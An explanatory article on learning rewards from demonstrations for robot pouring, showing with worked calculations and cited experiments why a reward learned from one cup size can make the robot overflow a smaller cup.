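# Why rewards learned from demonstrations fail on unfamiliar objects: robot pouring and cup size

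## From demonstrated pours to a learned reward

Learning from demonstration means teaching a robot a task by showing it examples instead of programming each movement. Pouring is one of the standard test tasks. It is easy to show but hard to write down as rules, because the result depends on the shape of both cups, the liquid, and how far and how fast the robot tilts. In one version of the method, the robot first uses the examples to learn a score for how well a pour is going, called a learned reward, and then practises until its own pours score well.

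Suppose a person guides a robot arm through a few dozen pours, always from the same jug into the same wide mug. The robot learns a score from these pours, practises to raise it and fills the mug reliably. When someone replaces the mug with a small espresso cup, the robot tilts the jug as before and the cup overflows. The goal is still to get the liquid into the cup, but the score meant to capture that goal did not prevent the spill and may even have rewarded it.

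The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, including its joint angles, the jug's position and the camera's view of the scene. An *action* is the next command to the motors. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task by guiding the arm, operating it remotely or working in front of a camera. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A *reward function* scores states, actions or whole trajectories, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. (Some papers use a *cost*, which is a reward with the sign flipped.) The *source cup* is the container the robot pours from, here the jug, and the *receiving cup* is the one it pours into. The *dynamics* determine how a state and an action lead to the next state. The tilt that half fills a mug overfills an espresso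 cup, so changing the receiving cup changes the dynamics as well as the camera's view.

### Three uses for a demonstration

The most direct way to use a demonstration is to replay the recorded motion with some adjustment. Khan, Hernandez Moreno and Le (2026), in *One-Shot Learning for Double-Shot Latte Art*, recorded a barista pouring a heart of milk and adapted that one pour to a bigger cup. They cut the recording into five phases and encoded each as a dynamic movement primitive, a set of equations in which a damped spring pulls the jug towards an end point while an extra force, fitted to the recording, shapes the path to match the barista's. The end point can be set freely, and moving it shifts the stroke. To get from a 280 mL cup with an 80 mm rim to a 400 mL cup with a 90 mm rim, they moved one end point by 7 mm, a distance found by repeated adjustment. They also increased the milk from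 250 to 350 mL and doubled the espresso. The heart landed in the middle of the larger cup and looked much like the one in the smaller cup.

A trajectory carried over there, mostly because people tuned the offset and measured out the milk to suit the cup. The system does not sense the liquid, so it could not have stopped pouring early if someone had filled the jug for the large cup and set down the small one.

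Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions instead of following a fixed path. Each training example pairs an observation with the action the person took, and training makes those actions as probable as possible under the policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a person can show how firmly to grip a wet cup much more easily than specify it. It also notes that a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can lead to an observation that no demonstration contains. The policy then has nothing to copy, and its errors compound. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) details a well-known remedy called DAgger. The robot runs its own policy, an expert supplies the right action for every state the robot reached, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. If the robot runs with only one cup, this adds examples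 of more states with that cup but none with other cups.

A learned policy can also use a signal other than a reward to determine when to stop pouring. In *FlowVLA* (2026), a system for pouring measured amounts, the robot starts its return motion based on a predicted final mass.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns from demonstrations in two steps. It first searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores well, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy that earns a lot of that reward. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem in this form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They preferred to learn a reward because they considered the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task," a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

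Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at junctions the expert never visited. A learned reward may instead capture the expert's preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which also applies to streets nobody demonstrated. In pouring, the right turn corresponds to "tilt this far for this long", which doesn't make sense for an espresso cup. The preference corresponds to "liquid in the cup is good, liquid on the table is bad", which still applies when the cup is that small.

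There are two further arguments for learning a reward first. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy its responses are, is likely to make a copied policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward function still applies after such a change, and the robot can train a new policy on it. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, add that a policy trained by reinforcement learning avoids the compounding errors of cloning.

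The argument so far assumes the right reward function. A learned reward is fitted to data, so the argument applies to it only to the extent that the fit captured the goal. A central difficulty in Ng and Russell's paper is that many reward functions are compatible with the same observed behaviour. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can "in principle" transfer to new dynamics, whereas a cloned policy stays tied to the dynamics it was trained on. They add that demonstrations under one set of dynamics only partly determine the reward.

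"Transfer" can also mean two different procedures. In *policy transfer*, the robot runs its old policy unchanged in the new setting. In *reward transfer*, it uses the old learned reward to train a new policy in the new setting. The arguments above are all for reward transfer. A good reward function doesn't help a robot that pours into an espresso cup with the policy it learned on the mug, because the robot doesn't use the reward during the pour. It has to practise on the new cup, in simulation or for real, before the reward can help.

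### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so an IRL method needs a way to choose among them. The common one comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles randomness in the environment more carefully. Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe it in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

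The derivation starts from features, measurable properties of a trajectory such as how long the source cup stays upright. Many probability distributions over trajectories would match the average features of the demonstrations. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, so that the model commits to as little as possible beyond the data. Gammelli and colleagues show that this distribution has an exponential form. Writing τ for a trajectory and R(τ) for its total reward,

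p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(R(τ)) dτ.

The normalising term Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. (This version assumes that an action always has the same result. With random dynamics, the exponential is also multiplied by the probabilities of the state changes.) If only two pours were possible, a clean one with reward 2 and a spill with reward 0, the probability of the clean pour would be e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model therefore allows for an imperfect demonstrator, who will sometimes produce a worse pour but seldom a much worse one.

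Training looks for the reward function that makes the N recorded demonstrations most probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a loss to minimise:

L(R) = −(1/N) Σ R(τᵢ) + log Z, with the sum over the demonstrations.

The first term falls as the demonstrations score higher. On its own it would be useless, because adding points to every trajectory would lower it forever. The second term, log Z, prevents this. Adding ten points to every trajectory lowers the first term by ten but raises log Z by ten, so the loss doesn't change. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so the demonstrations have to score high *relative to* the alternatives, especially those that currently score high.

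For a robot arm nobody can add up all possible trajectories, so practical methods estimate Z from a sample. They let a policy produce M trajectories and average exp(R(τ))/q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability with which the policy produced each one. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the policy favours some trajectories over others. The estimate is best when the sample contains plenty of trajectories with high reward, which means the policy has to be fairly good already at earning a reward that is still changing. Hence a loop:

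1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Update the reward function, raising it on the demonstrations and lowering it on recorded trajectories, most strongly on those that score well.
3. Update the policy so that it earns more under the new reward, and go back to the start.

If the loop converges, the robot's trajectories end up resembling the demonstrated ones. The alternatives in the second step all come from the robot's own practice with the cups in front of it. If it always practices with the same pair, no term in the loss involves any other cup. Szot and colleagues find that rewards learned with this objective tend to overfit to the demonstrations.

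Adversarial methods turn the same loop into a contest between the policy and a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell demonstrated behaviour from the robot's, while the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), the discriminator has the form D = exp(R) / (exp(R) + π), where R is the learned reward and π is the probability the policy gives to the action. R can be extracted after training. Fu and colleagues designed the method to learn rewards that still work when the dynamics change, and report that it did so far better than earlier methods.

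Simpler methods learn a reward without the contest. A success classifier is a network trained on labelled images to tell a finished pour from an unfinished one, and its estimated probability of success serves as the reward. A progress model outputs a number that rises as the task advances, so the robot has feedback to learn from before its first success.

### Almonds and phone videos

Two papers from 2016 describe early learned rewards for pouring. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) ran the maximum-entropy loop on a PR2, a research robot with seven-jointed arms. Earlier methods often solved the whole control problem again after every change to the reward. *Guided Cost Learning* instead alternated between small improvements to the policy and updates to the cost function, which it used in place of a reward.

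For the pouring task, the researchers guided the arm by hand through thirty demonstrations, with the receiving cup at a different place within a 28 by 13 cm rectangle each time. The robot had to keep the source cup upright until it reached the receiving cup and then rotate it. It was not given the receiving cup's coordinates and had to infer them from two points in the camera image. A separate network, which had learned to compress the 3,000 camera images from the demonstrations, supplied these points. The cost function's inputs were the positions and speeds of the two points and the gripper. None of these inputs measures the receiving cup's width, capacity or *fill fraction*, the volume in the cup divided by its capacity.

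They also built in two assumptions to keep the neural network from fitting noise. The first is that the cost changes smoothly over time. The second is that it falls steadily during a demonstration, which means the person pouring is always getting closer to finishing.

Each pour used fifteen almonds, and the score was the share that ended up in the receiving cup, averaged over two test positions. A policy trained at the test position while the cost was still being updated scored 84.7%, or between twelve and thirteen almonds. An older maximum-entropy method scored 10%. Finn and colleagues also tried a much simpler "affine" cost, which in effect measures the squared distance of the raw inputs from a fixed target. It scored 0%. They conclude that pouring needs a more expressive function, which seems plausible because "stay upright, then tip over once you arrive" is hard to express as a distance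 from a single configuration.

When Finn and colleagues froze the learned cost and trained a new policy on it from scratch, which is reward transfer in the strict sense, the score fell to 34%, about five almonds in fifteen, even though only the position of the receiving cup had changed. This result is the most relevant to a new cup, but they reported no test with a cup of another size, and almonds, unlike liquids, do not slosh or run down the outside of a cup.

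The same robot also learned to put a plate into a slot of a dish rack, and in that task the frozen cost worked for new slot positions every time. Finn and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of pouring, but the inputs may also have mattered. In the plate task, the cost function received the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so its inputs stayed much the same when the slot moved. In the pouring task, the network had to work out the relation to the target from image points. If this reading is right, a learned reward carries over most easily to changes that its designers have already factored out of the inputs, which they had not done for cup size.

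Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, learned a pouring reward without using the robot, from eleven phone videos of people pouring, each a few dozen frames long. They passed every frame through an image-recognition network that others had trained on photographs, and used its internal activations, about 1.45 million numbers per frame, to describe the scene. An algorithm then cut each video into steps so that the frames within a step looked as similar as possible. With two steps, the cut usually fell where the glass was about half full. They trained a simple classifier to recognise each step, and the reward was a weighted sum of the classifiers' outputs, with each step given twice the weight of the one before.

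Sermanet and colleagues present this as a drastic simplification of maximum-entropy IRL. They treat every feature at every moment as independent of all the others, so they can calculate Z with a formula and don't need the practice loop. With eleven videos, they preferred a crude model to one that would memorise them.

The researchers compared the frames in which the reward detected a step in test videos with the frames a person had marked. They scored the match by dividing the overlap between the two sets of frames by their union. The classifier scored 69.2% for two steps, against 31.1% for random guessing, and 49.6% for three steps, against 25.1%. The test set included awkward cases, such as a glass that was full from the start and a bottle with its cap on, and the reward mostly followed how full the glass looked. In one video the reward stayed flat while liquid ran into the glass. The researchers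 suspect the liquid was too transparent for the network to distinguish it from the glass.

A score that follows apparent fullness may work across cup sizes, because a small glass looks full after less liquid. But the paper does not break down the results by glass size, and the camera's viewpoint was fixed. The score also levels off at its maximum when the glass is full, so it may not change when the liquid overflows. The pouring reward was never used to train a robot. Only the door-opening reward was, and with it a real arm went from opening the door about one time in ten to opening it consistently.

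### Three failures behind one spill

An overflowing espresso cup looks the same whether the fault lies in the robot's perception, its policy or its reward function, but each fault needs a different repair.

In a *perception failure*, the robot misjudges the cup's position, size or fill level, and so acts on wrong information. The robot trials in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) include a probable case. A policy would grasp the source cup correctly but begin to pour before the two cups were aligned. Both cups were red, and the researchers suspect that the network had trouble distinguishing cups that were close together from cups that were aligned. Policies with other vision networks made the same mistake. If the researchers are right, a better reward would not have prevented it, because the robot could not tell that the cups were misaligned.

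In a *policy failure*, the reward function correctly ranks a clean pour into the espresso cup above a spill, but the robot does not pour cleanly. It may still be running the policy it learned on the mug, or it may have practised too little with the espresso cup. More practice with the same reward should fix this.

In a *reward failure*, the learned reward gives a high score to a pour that spills. For example, a reward learned from mug pours might give the highest score for holding the jug tilted as long as the demonstrator did, even if the cup overflows. With practice, the robot then overflows the cup more reliably because it gets better at earning that reward.

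The almond experiment shows how one can start to separate these explanations. The 84.7% policy and the 34% policy used the same robot, camera and test positions. The main difference was whether the cost function kept learning at the new position or stayed frozen. That makes poor vision an unlikely cause and points to the cost function. Finn and colleagues also attribute the failure to the cost function, which they describe as valid only near the demonstrations. However, a policy trained from scratch on a frozen cost may also fail because it had too little practice, and it would take further tests to separate that from a fault in the cost function.

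When the reward function works from camera images, perception errors are harder to separate from reward errors. In the video with the transparent liquid, the score was wrong because the network missed the liquid. If the score would have been right had the network detected the liquid, the repair is to make the liquid easier to detect, for example by colouring it or putting a scale under the cup. If the network would still have given a flooded table a high score, the reward function has to change.

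## How a different cup changes the pour

When a robot repeats a learned motion over a smaller cup, the liquid may overflow or the stream may miss the cup. Both effects can be calculated for two straight-sided receiving cups, measured on the inside. Cup A, used in the demonstrations, is 80 mm wide and 100 mm tall and holds about 500 mL. Cup B is 65 mm wide and 75 mm tall and holds about 250 mL. The demonstrator pours 300 mL into cup A with the lip of the source cup 100 mm above A's rim. The robot then repeats that motion exactly, with cup B where A stood.

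| | Cup A | Cup B |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 503 mL | 249 mL |
| Result of a 300 mL pour | 60% full | full, with 51 mL over the side |
| Rise in level per 10 mL | 2.0 mm | 3.0 mm |
| Drop from lip to rim | 100 mm | 125 mm |
| Distance the stream travels sideways | 43 mm | 48 mm |
| Margin between stream and nearest rim | 40 mm | 27 mm |
| Stream speeds that land in the cup | 0.02 to 0.58 m/s | 0.06 to 0.47 m/s |

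### Capacity

Cup B is full when the robot still has a sixth of the pour to go. Stopping then would prevent the overflow but leave the cup too full to carry. The robot should fill the same fraction of the cup as the person did in the demonstration. To do that, it has to pour about 150 mL, half of what the person poured, by changing the tilt or the duration.

The level also rises one and a half times as fast in B, so it overshoots by more if the robot reacts late. Misjudging the level by a given height, however, causes a larger error in volume in a wider cup. The system in *Accurate Pouring with an Autonomous Robot Using an RGB-D Camera* (2018) poured to a target height, and its errors in height, converted to volume, averaged 30.5 mL in the widest of three cups and 13.2 and 23.9 mL in the other two. By the same conversion, misjudging the level by 5 mm means an error of 25 mL in A and only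 17 mL in B. But B has less room to spare, and 5 mm is nearly 7% of its height, compared with 5% of A's.

The robot also cannot stop the flow at once, because liquid keeps leaving the source cup while the robot turns it upright. In the coffee-pot demonstrations for *FlowVLA*, a median of 5.4 g flowed out during this movement. The system predicts this amount and starts turning the source upright when the mass already poured plus the predicted amount reaches the target. Without the prediction, its average error rose from 13.2 to 19.1 g. Cup A at 60% full has room for that much extra liquid, but a cup filled close to the brim would overflow.

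### Aim

Liquid that leaves the lip horizontally takes t = √(2y/g) to fall a height y, where g is 9.81 m/s², and a stream with speed v travels v·t sideways in that time. At 0.3 m/s, the 100 mm drop to A's rim takes 0.143 seconds, and the stream travels 43 mm sideways. If the demonstrator placed the lip so that the stream reaches the centre of A, it enters 40 mm from the rim.

Cup B's rim is 25 mm lower, so the stream falls for 0.160 seconds and lands 48 mm out, about 5 mm past the centre. Since B's radius is 32.5 mm, the margin shrinks to about 27 mm. The narrower rim accounts for 7.5 mm of the loss and the longer fall for the other 5 mm.

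A steady stream would still go into B easily. But a real stream speeds up as the flow builds and slows to a trickle at the end, and with the lip fixed in place, the range of speeds that lands the stream in the cup is narrower for B than for A. Slow speeds are the bigger problem, because the lip sits 3 mm outside A's rim but 10 mm outside B's, so a trickle that would just reach A falls short of B. The formula is also least reliable for trickles. *The effect of surface wettability on inertial pouring flows* (2015) explains that liquid poured too slowly tends to run down the underside of the spout, which is called the "teapot effect". The robot may therefore spill at the start and end of a pour even if the main stream lands in the cup.

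The same parabola is good enough for planning. Pan and Manocha (2016), in *Motion Planning for Fluid Manipulation using Simplified Dynamics*, described the liquid with only two numbers, the volume left in the source container and the speed of the outflow. Their planner searches for a smooth arm motion that keeps the parabola passing through the centre of the receiving container's opening. Planning took minutes, compared with hours using a full fluid simulation. Pan and Manocha ignored what happens after the liquid enters the container and assumed that none of it then spills. Such a planner would correct the 5 mm aiming error over cup B and then pour in all 300 mL.

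### A different source cup

Changing the source cup alters the moment when the flow starts. Let a cylindrical source cup have height H and inner radius r, and let the liquid stand at height h while the cup is upright. When the robot tilts the cup by an angle θ, the liquid's surface stays level, so it slopes relative to the cup. The volume has not changed yet, so the surface still crosses the cup's axis at height h. On the pouring side it climbs by r·tan θ, and the liquid starts to flow when it reaches the lip:

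h + r·tan θ = H, so tan θ = (H − h)/r.

The surface sinks by the same amount on the opposite side. The formula holds only if the liquid still covers the whole base, which requires h to be at least H/2.

A source cup of height H = 100 mm, filled to h = 60 mm, starts to pour at 45 degrees if its radius is 40 mm and at 53 degrees if its radius is 30 mm. If the robot tilts at a steady 10 degrees per second, the narrower cup starts about 0.8 seconds later. If the robot stops tilting at 50 degrees and waits, the wider cup releases about 39 mL and the narrower one releases nothing. Raising the fill level to 80 mm lowers the wider cup's starting angle to 27 degrees.

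The 39 mL comes from a rule that works for any container shape. A tilted container can hold at most the volume below a level plane through its lip, and any excess runs out. *See the Glass Half Full* (2017) applied the rule to 3D models of containers, then tested whether a network could predict the remaining liquid from only a single photograph and a tilt angle. Pan and Manocha also needed the rate of flow, so they computed a separate table for each source container, giving the cross-section of the outflow at every degree of tilt and every liquid level.

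*FlowVLA* also used a separate model for each source container. Besides the coffee pot, the tests covered a kettle, a soy-sauce dispenser and an oil dispenser, each with its own liquid and demonstrations. Of these three, the kettle had the fastest flow, because of its wide opening, and the largest relative error, 15%. This fits the idea that timing errors matter more when the flow is fast. The tests show that the method can be retrained for another container, but they don't measure how a policy or estimator trained on one container performs on another.

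### Causes of spills in 6,000 simulated pours

Capacity, aim and the source cup interact, so it is not obvious which of them caused a particular spill. In *Robot Pouring*, Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025) investigated this with 6,000 simulated pours. A simulated arm moved a source container of about 515 mL, filled with 15 mm marbles to varying levels, to a set position relative to the receiving container's rim. It then rotated the source at a constant speed to a fixed angle and emptied it. The source's fill level and the receiving container's height and width varied randomly between trials, with the receiving container having between half and twice the source's capacity. A trial counted as a spill if even one marble ended up outside. The arm learned no policy or reward, so the study tested one fixed trajectory under changes in container size and poured amount.

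The researchers ran a causal discovery algorithm, which checks which variables remain related when others are held constant. It found three direct causes of spilling: the diameter of the receiving container's rim relative to the source's, how full the source container was, and the volume poured relative to the receiving container's capacity. They then used neural networks to estimate how often the robot would spill if one of these variables were set to a chosen value.

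The rim ratio had the clearest effect. The probability of a spill was about 90% below a ratio of 0.8, dropped steeply between 0.8 and 1.1, and was low above 1.1. A fuller source container raised the probability from about 20% to 60%. When the marbles exceeded the receiving container's capacity, the estimated probability rose to at most 88%, although a large excess should make a spill almost certain. Maldonado and colleagues suspect that the network smoothed out the jump in probability. The receiving container's capacity alone was almost uninformative. The spill probability stayed just under 50% across the whole range because the effect of capacity depends on how much the robot pours.

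Pouring from a source cup as wide as A into cup B gives a rim ratio of 0.81, which is at the bad end of the range where results change fastest. Water is probably easier to pour accurately than marbles, since it gathers into a stream while marbles leave across the width of the lip and bounce. The effect of overfilling should carry over to water more directly than the effect of rim ratio.

Maldonado and colleagues then used the estimates to choose a correction after each spill. They varied one setting while holding the others fixed. Among the values that lowered the predicted spill probability to below 10%, they chose the one closest to the original.

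Three of their examples show why the cause matters:

- A source container 51% full spilled into a receiving container with 70% of its capacity and 70% of its rim diameter. The marbles would have fitted. Pouring fewer of them would hardly have helped, but widening the rim ratio to 0.89 brought the predicted probability down to about 20%.
- A source container 91% full spilled into one with a slightly wider rim but only 69% of its capacity. The load was about a third more than the container could hold, so no change of rim would have rescued the pour. Cutting the fill to 53% brought the probability down to about 20%.
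- With a source 77% full, 79% of the capacity and nearly equal rims, either correction worked. Raising the rim ratio from 0.98 to 1.02 was enough, a difference a person would hardly notice.

In 3,000 new simulated pours, the robot spilled 1,216 times. The method found a better rim ratio for 97.9% of these spills, a better fill level for 59% and a better capacity for only 2.7%. When the researchers repeated the pours with the suggested changes, 88.7% of the pours with a new rim ratio and 86.9% of those with a new fill level succeeded.

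The high figure for rims is less useful to a robot than it looks, because changing the rim ratio means fetching another container, which doesn't help if someone has asked for coffee in a particular cup. The robot can pour less, but for about two in five spills the method found no amount that met the 10% threshold. The researchers held the motion fixed, so they could not test whether lowering the lip or tilting more slowly would have prevented those spills.

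### Giving the robot the cup's geometry

If a few measurable properties of the cups cause the trouble, one remedy is to measure them and adjust the motion. Brandl, Kroemer and Peters (2014) did this in *Generalizing Pouring Actions Between Objects using Warped Parameters*. A person labels the rim, body and handle on a 3D scan of one known cup. When the robot meets a new container, the method aligns the two scans, stretches the known cup to the new one's proportions and matches their points to transfer the labels. From the labelled points, the robot computes the centre and radius of the opening, the height, the volume and the lip point, which is the part of the pouring cup's rim nearest to the other container. It also computes a reference tilt, the angle at which the pouring cup can hold exactly half its capacity.

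The robot stores the demonstrated motion as ratios. It divides the tilt by the reference tilt, the horizontal distance between lip and opening by the receiving container's radius, and the vertical distance by the source cup's height. To pour with new containers, it multiplies the ratios by the new measurements.

The tilt ratio works well for the cylindrical source cups above. Their reference tilts are 51 and 59 degrees, so flow begins at 0.88 of the reference tilt for the wider cup and 0.90 for the narrower one. The ratio nearly removes the 8-degree difference between the cups. For half-full cups, flow begins at a ratio of exactly 1, whatever the radius.

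The horizontal ratio is less convincing. In the demonstration with cup A, the lip is 43 mm from the centre, or 1.07 radii. For cup B, 1.07 radii is only 35 mm. The robot also lowers the lip to keep it 100 mm above the rim, so the stream still travels 43 mm and lands 8 mm past B's centre. That is 24 mm inside the rim, slightly worse than the 27 mm with no adjustment. A stream's reach depends on its speed and its drop, and neither shrinks when the receiving cup is smaller. The ratio makes more sense when the robot pours from just above the rim, because the stream then has little distance to travel.

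Brandl and colleagues guided a real robot's arm through ten demonstrations with a single pair of containers. For safety, the half-full cup held gel balls instead of liquid. The robot learned a distribution over trajectories from these demonstrations. It then poured from a shorter source cup into three new containers of various sizes and shapes: a large bowl, a small cup and a square bowl. It spilled only a couple of balls in total. However, the method doesn't use the receiving container's volume when it scales the motion, so a robot with 300 mL in its source cup would still overflow B.

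Brandl and colleagues handled such limits separately by training classifiers to predict, from similar ratios, whether liquid would leave one container and whether it would end up in the other. They trained each classifier on fifty simulated trials with one object and tested it on nine other objects. All did worse on the new objects, but those that used the ratios lost much less accuracy than those given raw distances and angles.

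López Guevara, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptable Pouring*, used the new cup's shape to test pours in simulation first. Their simulator, which came from video games, is fast, but they had to calibrate it because its settings do not correspond to physical properties such as viscosity. A real robot arm poured 200 g of water 32 times with different tilt speeds and final angles, and the researchers weighed the water that missed the cup. They used 28 of these pours to adjust the number of simulated particles and how strongly the particles stick together until the simulated spills matched the real ones. They used the other four to check the fit.

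They then gave the system three new receiving cups with different shapes and openings. For each cup, a search procedure chose a tilt speed and a horizontal distance between the cups to minimize spilling. One version searched only in simulation and then poured once. Another used only real pours, weighing the spill after each, and a third combined the two. On the easiest cup, real pours alone spilled the least on average. On the hardest cup, the combination did best, and on the remaining cup the differences were not statistically significant. Searching only in simulation has the practical advantage of requiring no cleanup during the search. The whole project took about 500 real pours and fifteen hours of work, most of it spent on setting up, weighing and cleaning.

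This experiment used a hand-written cost function, the mass of spilled water. It applied to new cups unchanged because spilled water counts the same whatever the cup. The robot still needed each cup's shape and position to predict the spill. The robot always emptied the source cup, so neither the tilt speed nor the horizontal distance could have prevented a spill when it poured 300 mL into B.

Two other papers address weaknesses of the simulation approach. *To Stir or Not to Stir* (2019) describes the calibration pours as cumbersome and replaces them with stirring. The robot moves a stick through the liquid and looks for simulator settings that reproduce the stick's angle. In *Reasoning About Liquids via Closed-Loop Simulation*, Schenck and Fox (2017) found that even a carefully tuned simulation drifts from the real liquid. They corrected it during the pour by shifting the simulated particles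 towards the liquid seen in camera images, where each pixel was marked as liquid or not. The robot could then estimate how much water was in an opaque container. It would need this estimate to know when to stop filling cup B.

Khan and colleagues' latte-art robot relied on a person to help adapt its pour to a larger cup. Its formula for moving a pour to another cup shifts the pattern to the new cup's centre, then moves it further out in proportion to the rim's diameter. For the larger cup, the researchers used only the shift, which they tuned by hand to 7 mm. They left scaling by diameter for future work, along with a camera to measure the cup.

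Khan and colleagues adjusted for the larger cup by using more milk. Milk volume and cup capacity both rose by roughly 40%, so the fill fraction stayed about the same. The tilt and timing of the pour did not change, because a fuller jug releases more milk over the same tilt. Part of the reason, as the source-cup formula shows, is that a higher level reaches the lip sooner. They measured the robot's motion closely for the smaller cup but judged the result in the larger one by eye. A robot can also look for such adjustments itself by practising with unfamiliar cups, as Huang, Wilches and Sun's robot did in *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* (2020).

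### What a reward would have to measure

In these experiments, people decided which properties of the cup mattered. A reward that is to guide practice on cup B has to depend on similar quantities, whether people write it or the robot learns it. A simple version would be

R = −a·|f − f*| − b·s,

where f is the fill fraction at the end of the pour, f* is the desired one, s is the spilled volume, and a and b are positive weights. With f* at 0.6, the demonstrated pour into cup A scores zero, the best possible. The same motion over cup B loses points both for a brimful cup and for 51 mL on the table. A pour of 150 mL into B scores zero again, although it differs from the demonstration in volume, depth of liquid and duration.

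The reward needs both the spilled volume and the fill fraction. A robot penalised only for spilling can get a perfect score by never pouring. López Guevara and colleagues avoided this by emptying the source cup every time. If the robot is rewarded only for a high fill fraction, overfilling doesn't lower its reward, because the fraction stays at 1 while the excess runs over the side. Including the spilled volume also accounts for causes of spilling that the geometry leaves out, such as a trickle down the outside of the spout.

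Neither term is much use before the liquid starts to move, when the robot still has to bring the source cup into place. For that stage, the reward needs the horizontal and vertical distances from the lip to the receiving cup's rim. A reward for holding the lip 200 mm above the table fits the demonstrated pour into A, but over B it results in a drop of 125 mm instead of 100 mm. A reward based on the distance to the rim would make the robot lower the lip.

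The fill fraction is the hardest of these quantities to observe. *FlowVLA* notes that the camera images and the robot's pose may barely change during a steady pour, so the moment to stop can look the same as a moment when the robot should keep pouring. More demonstrations did not solve this for a standard policy. With 1,453 demonstrations instead of 758, it grasped the coffee pot more often, but its success rate after a grasp rose only from 33.3% to 36.4%, and its average error remained around 70 g. These results are for a policy, but a reward computed from the same single images would have the same problem. It would need a view of the liquid level, a scale, or a running estimate of the amount poured, and to calculate the fill fraction it would also need the cup's capacity.

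Even a reward learner with all these measurements must determine which to use. In demonstrations with cup A alone, a liquid volume of 300 mL, a depth of 60 mm and a fill fraction of 0.6 always occur together, so a reward based on any one of them fits the demonstrations.

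## Why demonstrations with one cup size leave the reward undetermined

Demonstrations leave a reward *undetermined* when several reward functions fit them equally well but disagree elsewhere. This happens with rewards based on volume and on fill fraction when every pour goes into cup A. An invented example shows the consequences, using rounder numbers and only two quantities, the volume poured and the cup's capacity.

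### Two rewards that agree on one cup

In the example, every demonstration pours V = 300 mL into a cup with a capacity of C = 500 mL. Two reward functions that fit are:

- the *volume reward*, −(V − 300)², which is highest when the robot pours exactly 300 mL
- the *fraction reward*, −(V/C − 0.6)², which is highest when the robot pours 60% of the cup's capacity

V counts all the liquid poured, including any that overflows. With a 500 mL cup, the fraction reward is the volume reward divided by 250,000, so both rank all pours in the same order. With a 250 mL cup, the best pour is 150 mL under the fraction reward but still 300 mL under the volume reward, which is 50 mL more than the cup holds.

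A maximum-entropy learner can't use the difference in scale to choose between the two rewards. In that model, a larger weight on the reward means less scatter in the pours, so the learner fits the weight to the scatter in the demonstrations. If the person's pours vary around 300 mL with a standard deviation of 10 mL, the best weight is 0.005 for the volume reward and 1,250 for the fraction reward. With these weights, the two reward functions are equal for every pour into the 500 mL cup, and so are their losses. More pours into that cup make the weight estimates more precise but provide no evidence for one reward over the other.

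Either reward could be right, depending on the task. A cook who adds 300 mL of stock to a stew wants the same volume whatever the size of the pot, while someone serving coffee wants the cup comfortably full. Demonstrations with only one cup size are consistent with both goals.

Many rewards besides these two fit the demonstrations. Suppose the best volume is V* = a + bC for some numbers a and b, and the reward is −(V − a − bC)². The demonstrations then require only that a + 500b = 300, which infinitely many pairs (a, b) satisfy.

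| a | b | Rule | Best pour, 500 mL cup | Best pour, 250 mL cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | Always pour 300 mL | 300 mL | 300 mL, with 50 mL over the side |
| 100 | 0.4 | Pour 100 mL plus 40% of capacity | 300 mL | 200 mL |
| 0 | 0.6 | Fill to 60% | 300 mL | 150 mL |
| −200 | 1 | Leave 200 mL of room | 300 mL | 50 mL |

One demonstration of 150 mL in a 250 mL cup adds the equation a + 250b = 150. Subtracting it from the first equation gives 250b = 150, so b = 0.6 and a = 0, and only the 60% rule fits both equations.

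That result assumes that V* is linear in C. The curve V* = 0.6C + 0.002(C − 250)(C − 500) also fits both demonstrations, but it gives 1,350 mL for a 1,000 mL jug. The more flexible the reward function, the more cup sizes the demonstrations must cover to determine it.

The two cups must also differ enough in size. Suppose the second cup holds 480 mL, and the person pours 305 mL into the larger cup, which is 5 mL too much, and 283 mL into the smaller one, which is 5 mL too little. The line through these points has b = 1.1 and a = −245, so its target for a 250 mL cup is 30 mL, a fifth of the right amount. If the second cup holds 250 mL, the same errors make that target wrong by only 5 mL.

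### When colour changes with size

If the 500 mL cup is red and the 250 mL cup is blue, the rule "300 mL for red cups, 150 mL for blue ones" fits both demonstrations as well as the 60% rule does. Colour is a *spurious cue* here, a feature that correlates with success in the training data but does not cause it. Under the colour rule, a red 250 mL cup gets 300 mL and overflows, and a blue 500 mL cup gets 150 mL and ends up less than a third full.

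A learner may also rely on both features. If it averages the two rules, the target is still right for both demonstrated cups, but the target for a small red cup is 225 mL, which fills it to 90%. A test that only counted spills could easily miss this error. More demonstrations with the same two cups would not correct it, but a single demonstration of pouring 150 mL into a small red cup would rule out both the colour rule and the average.

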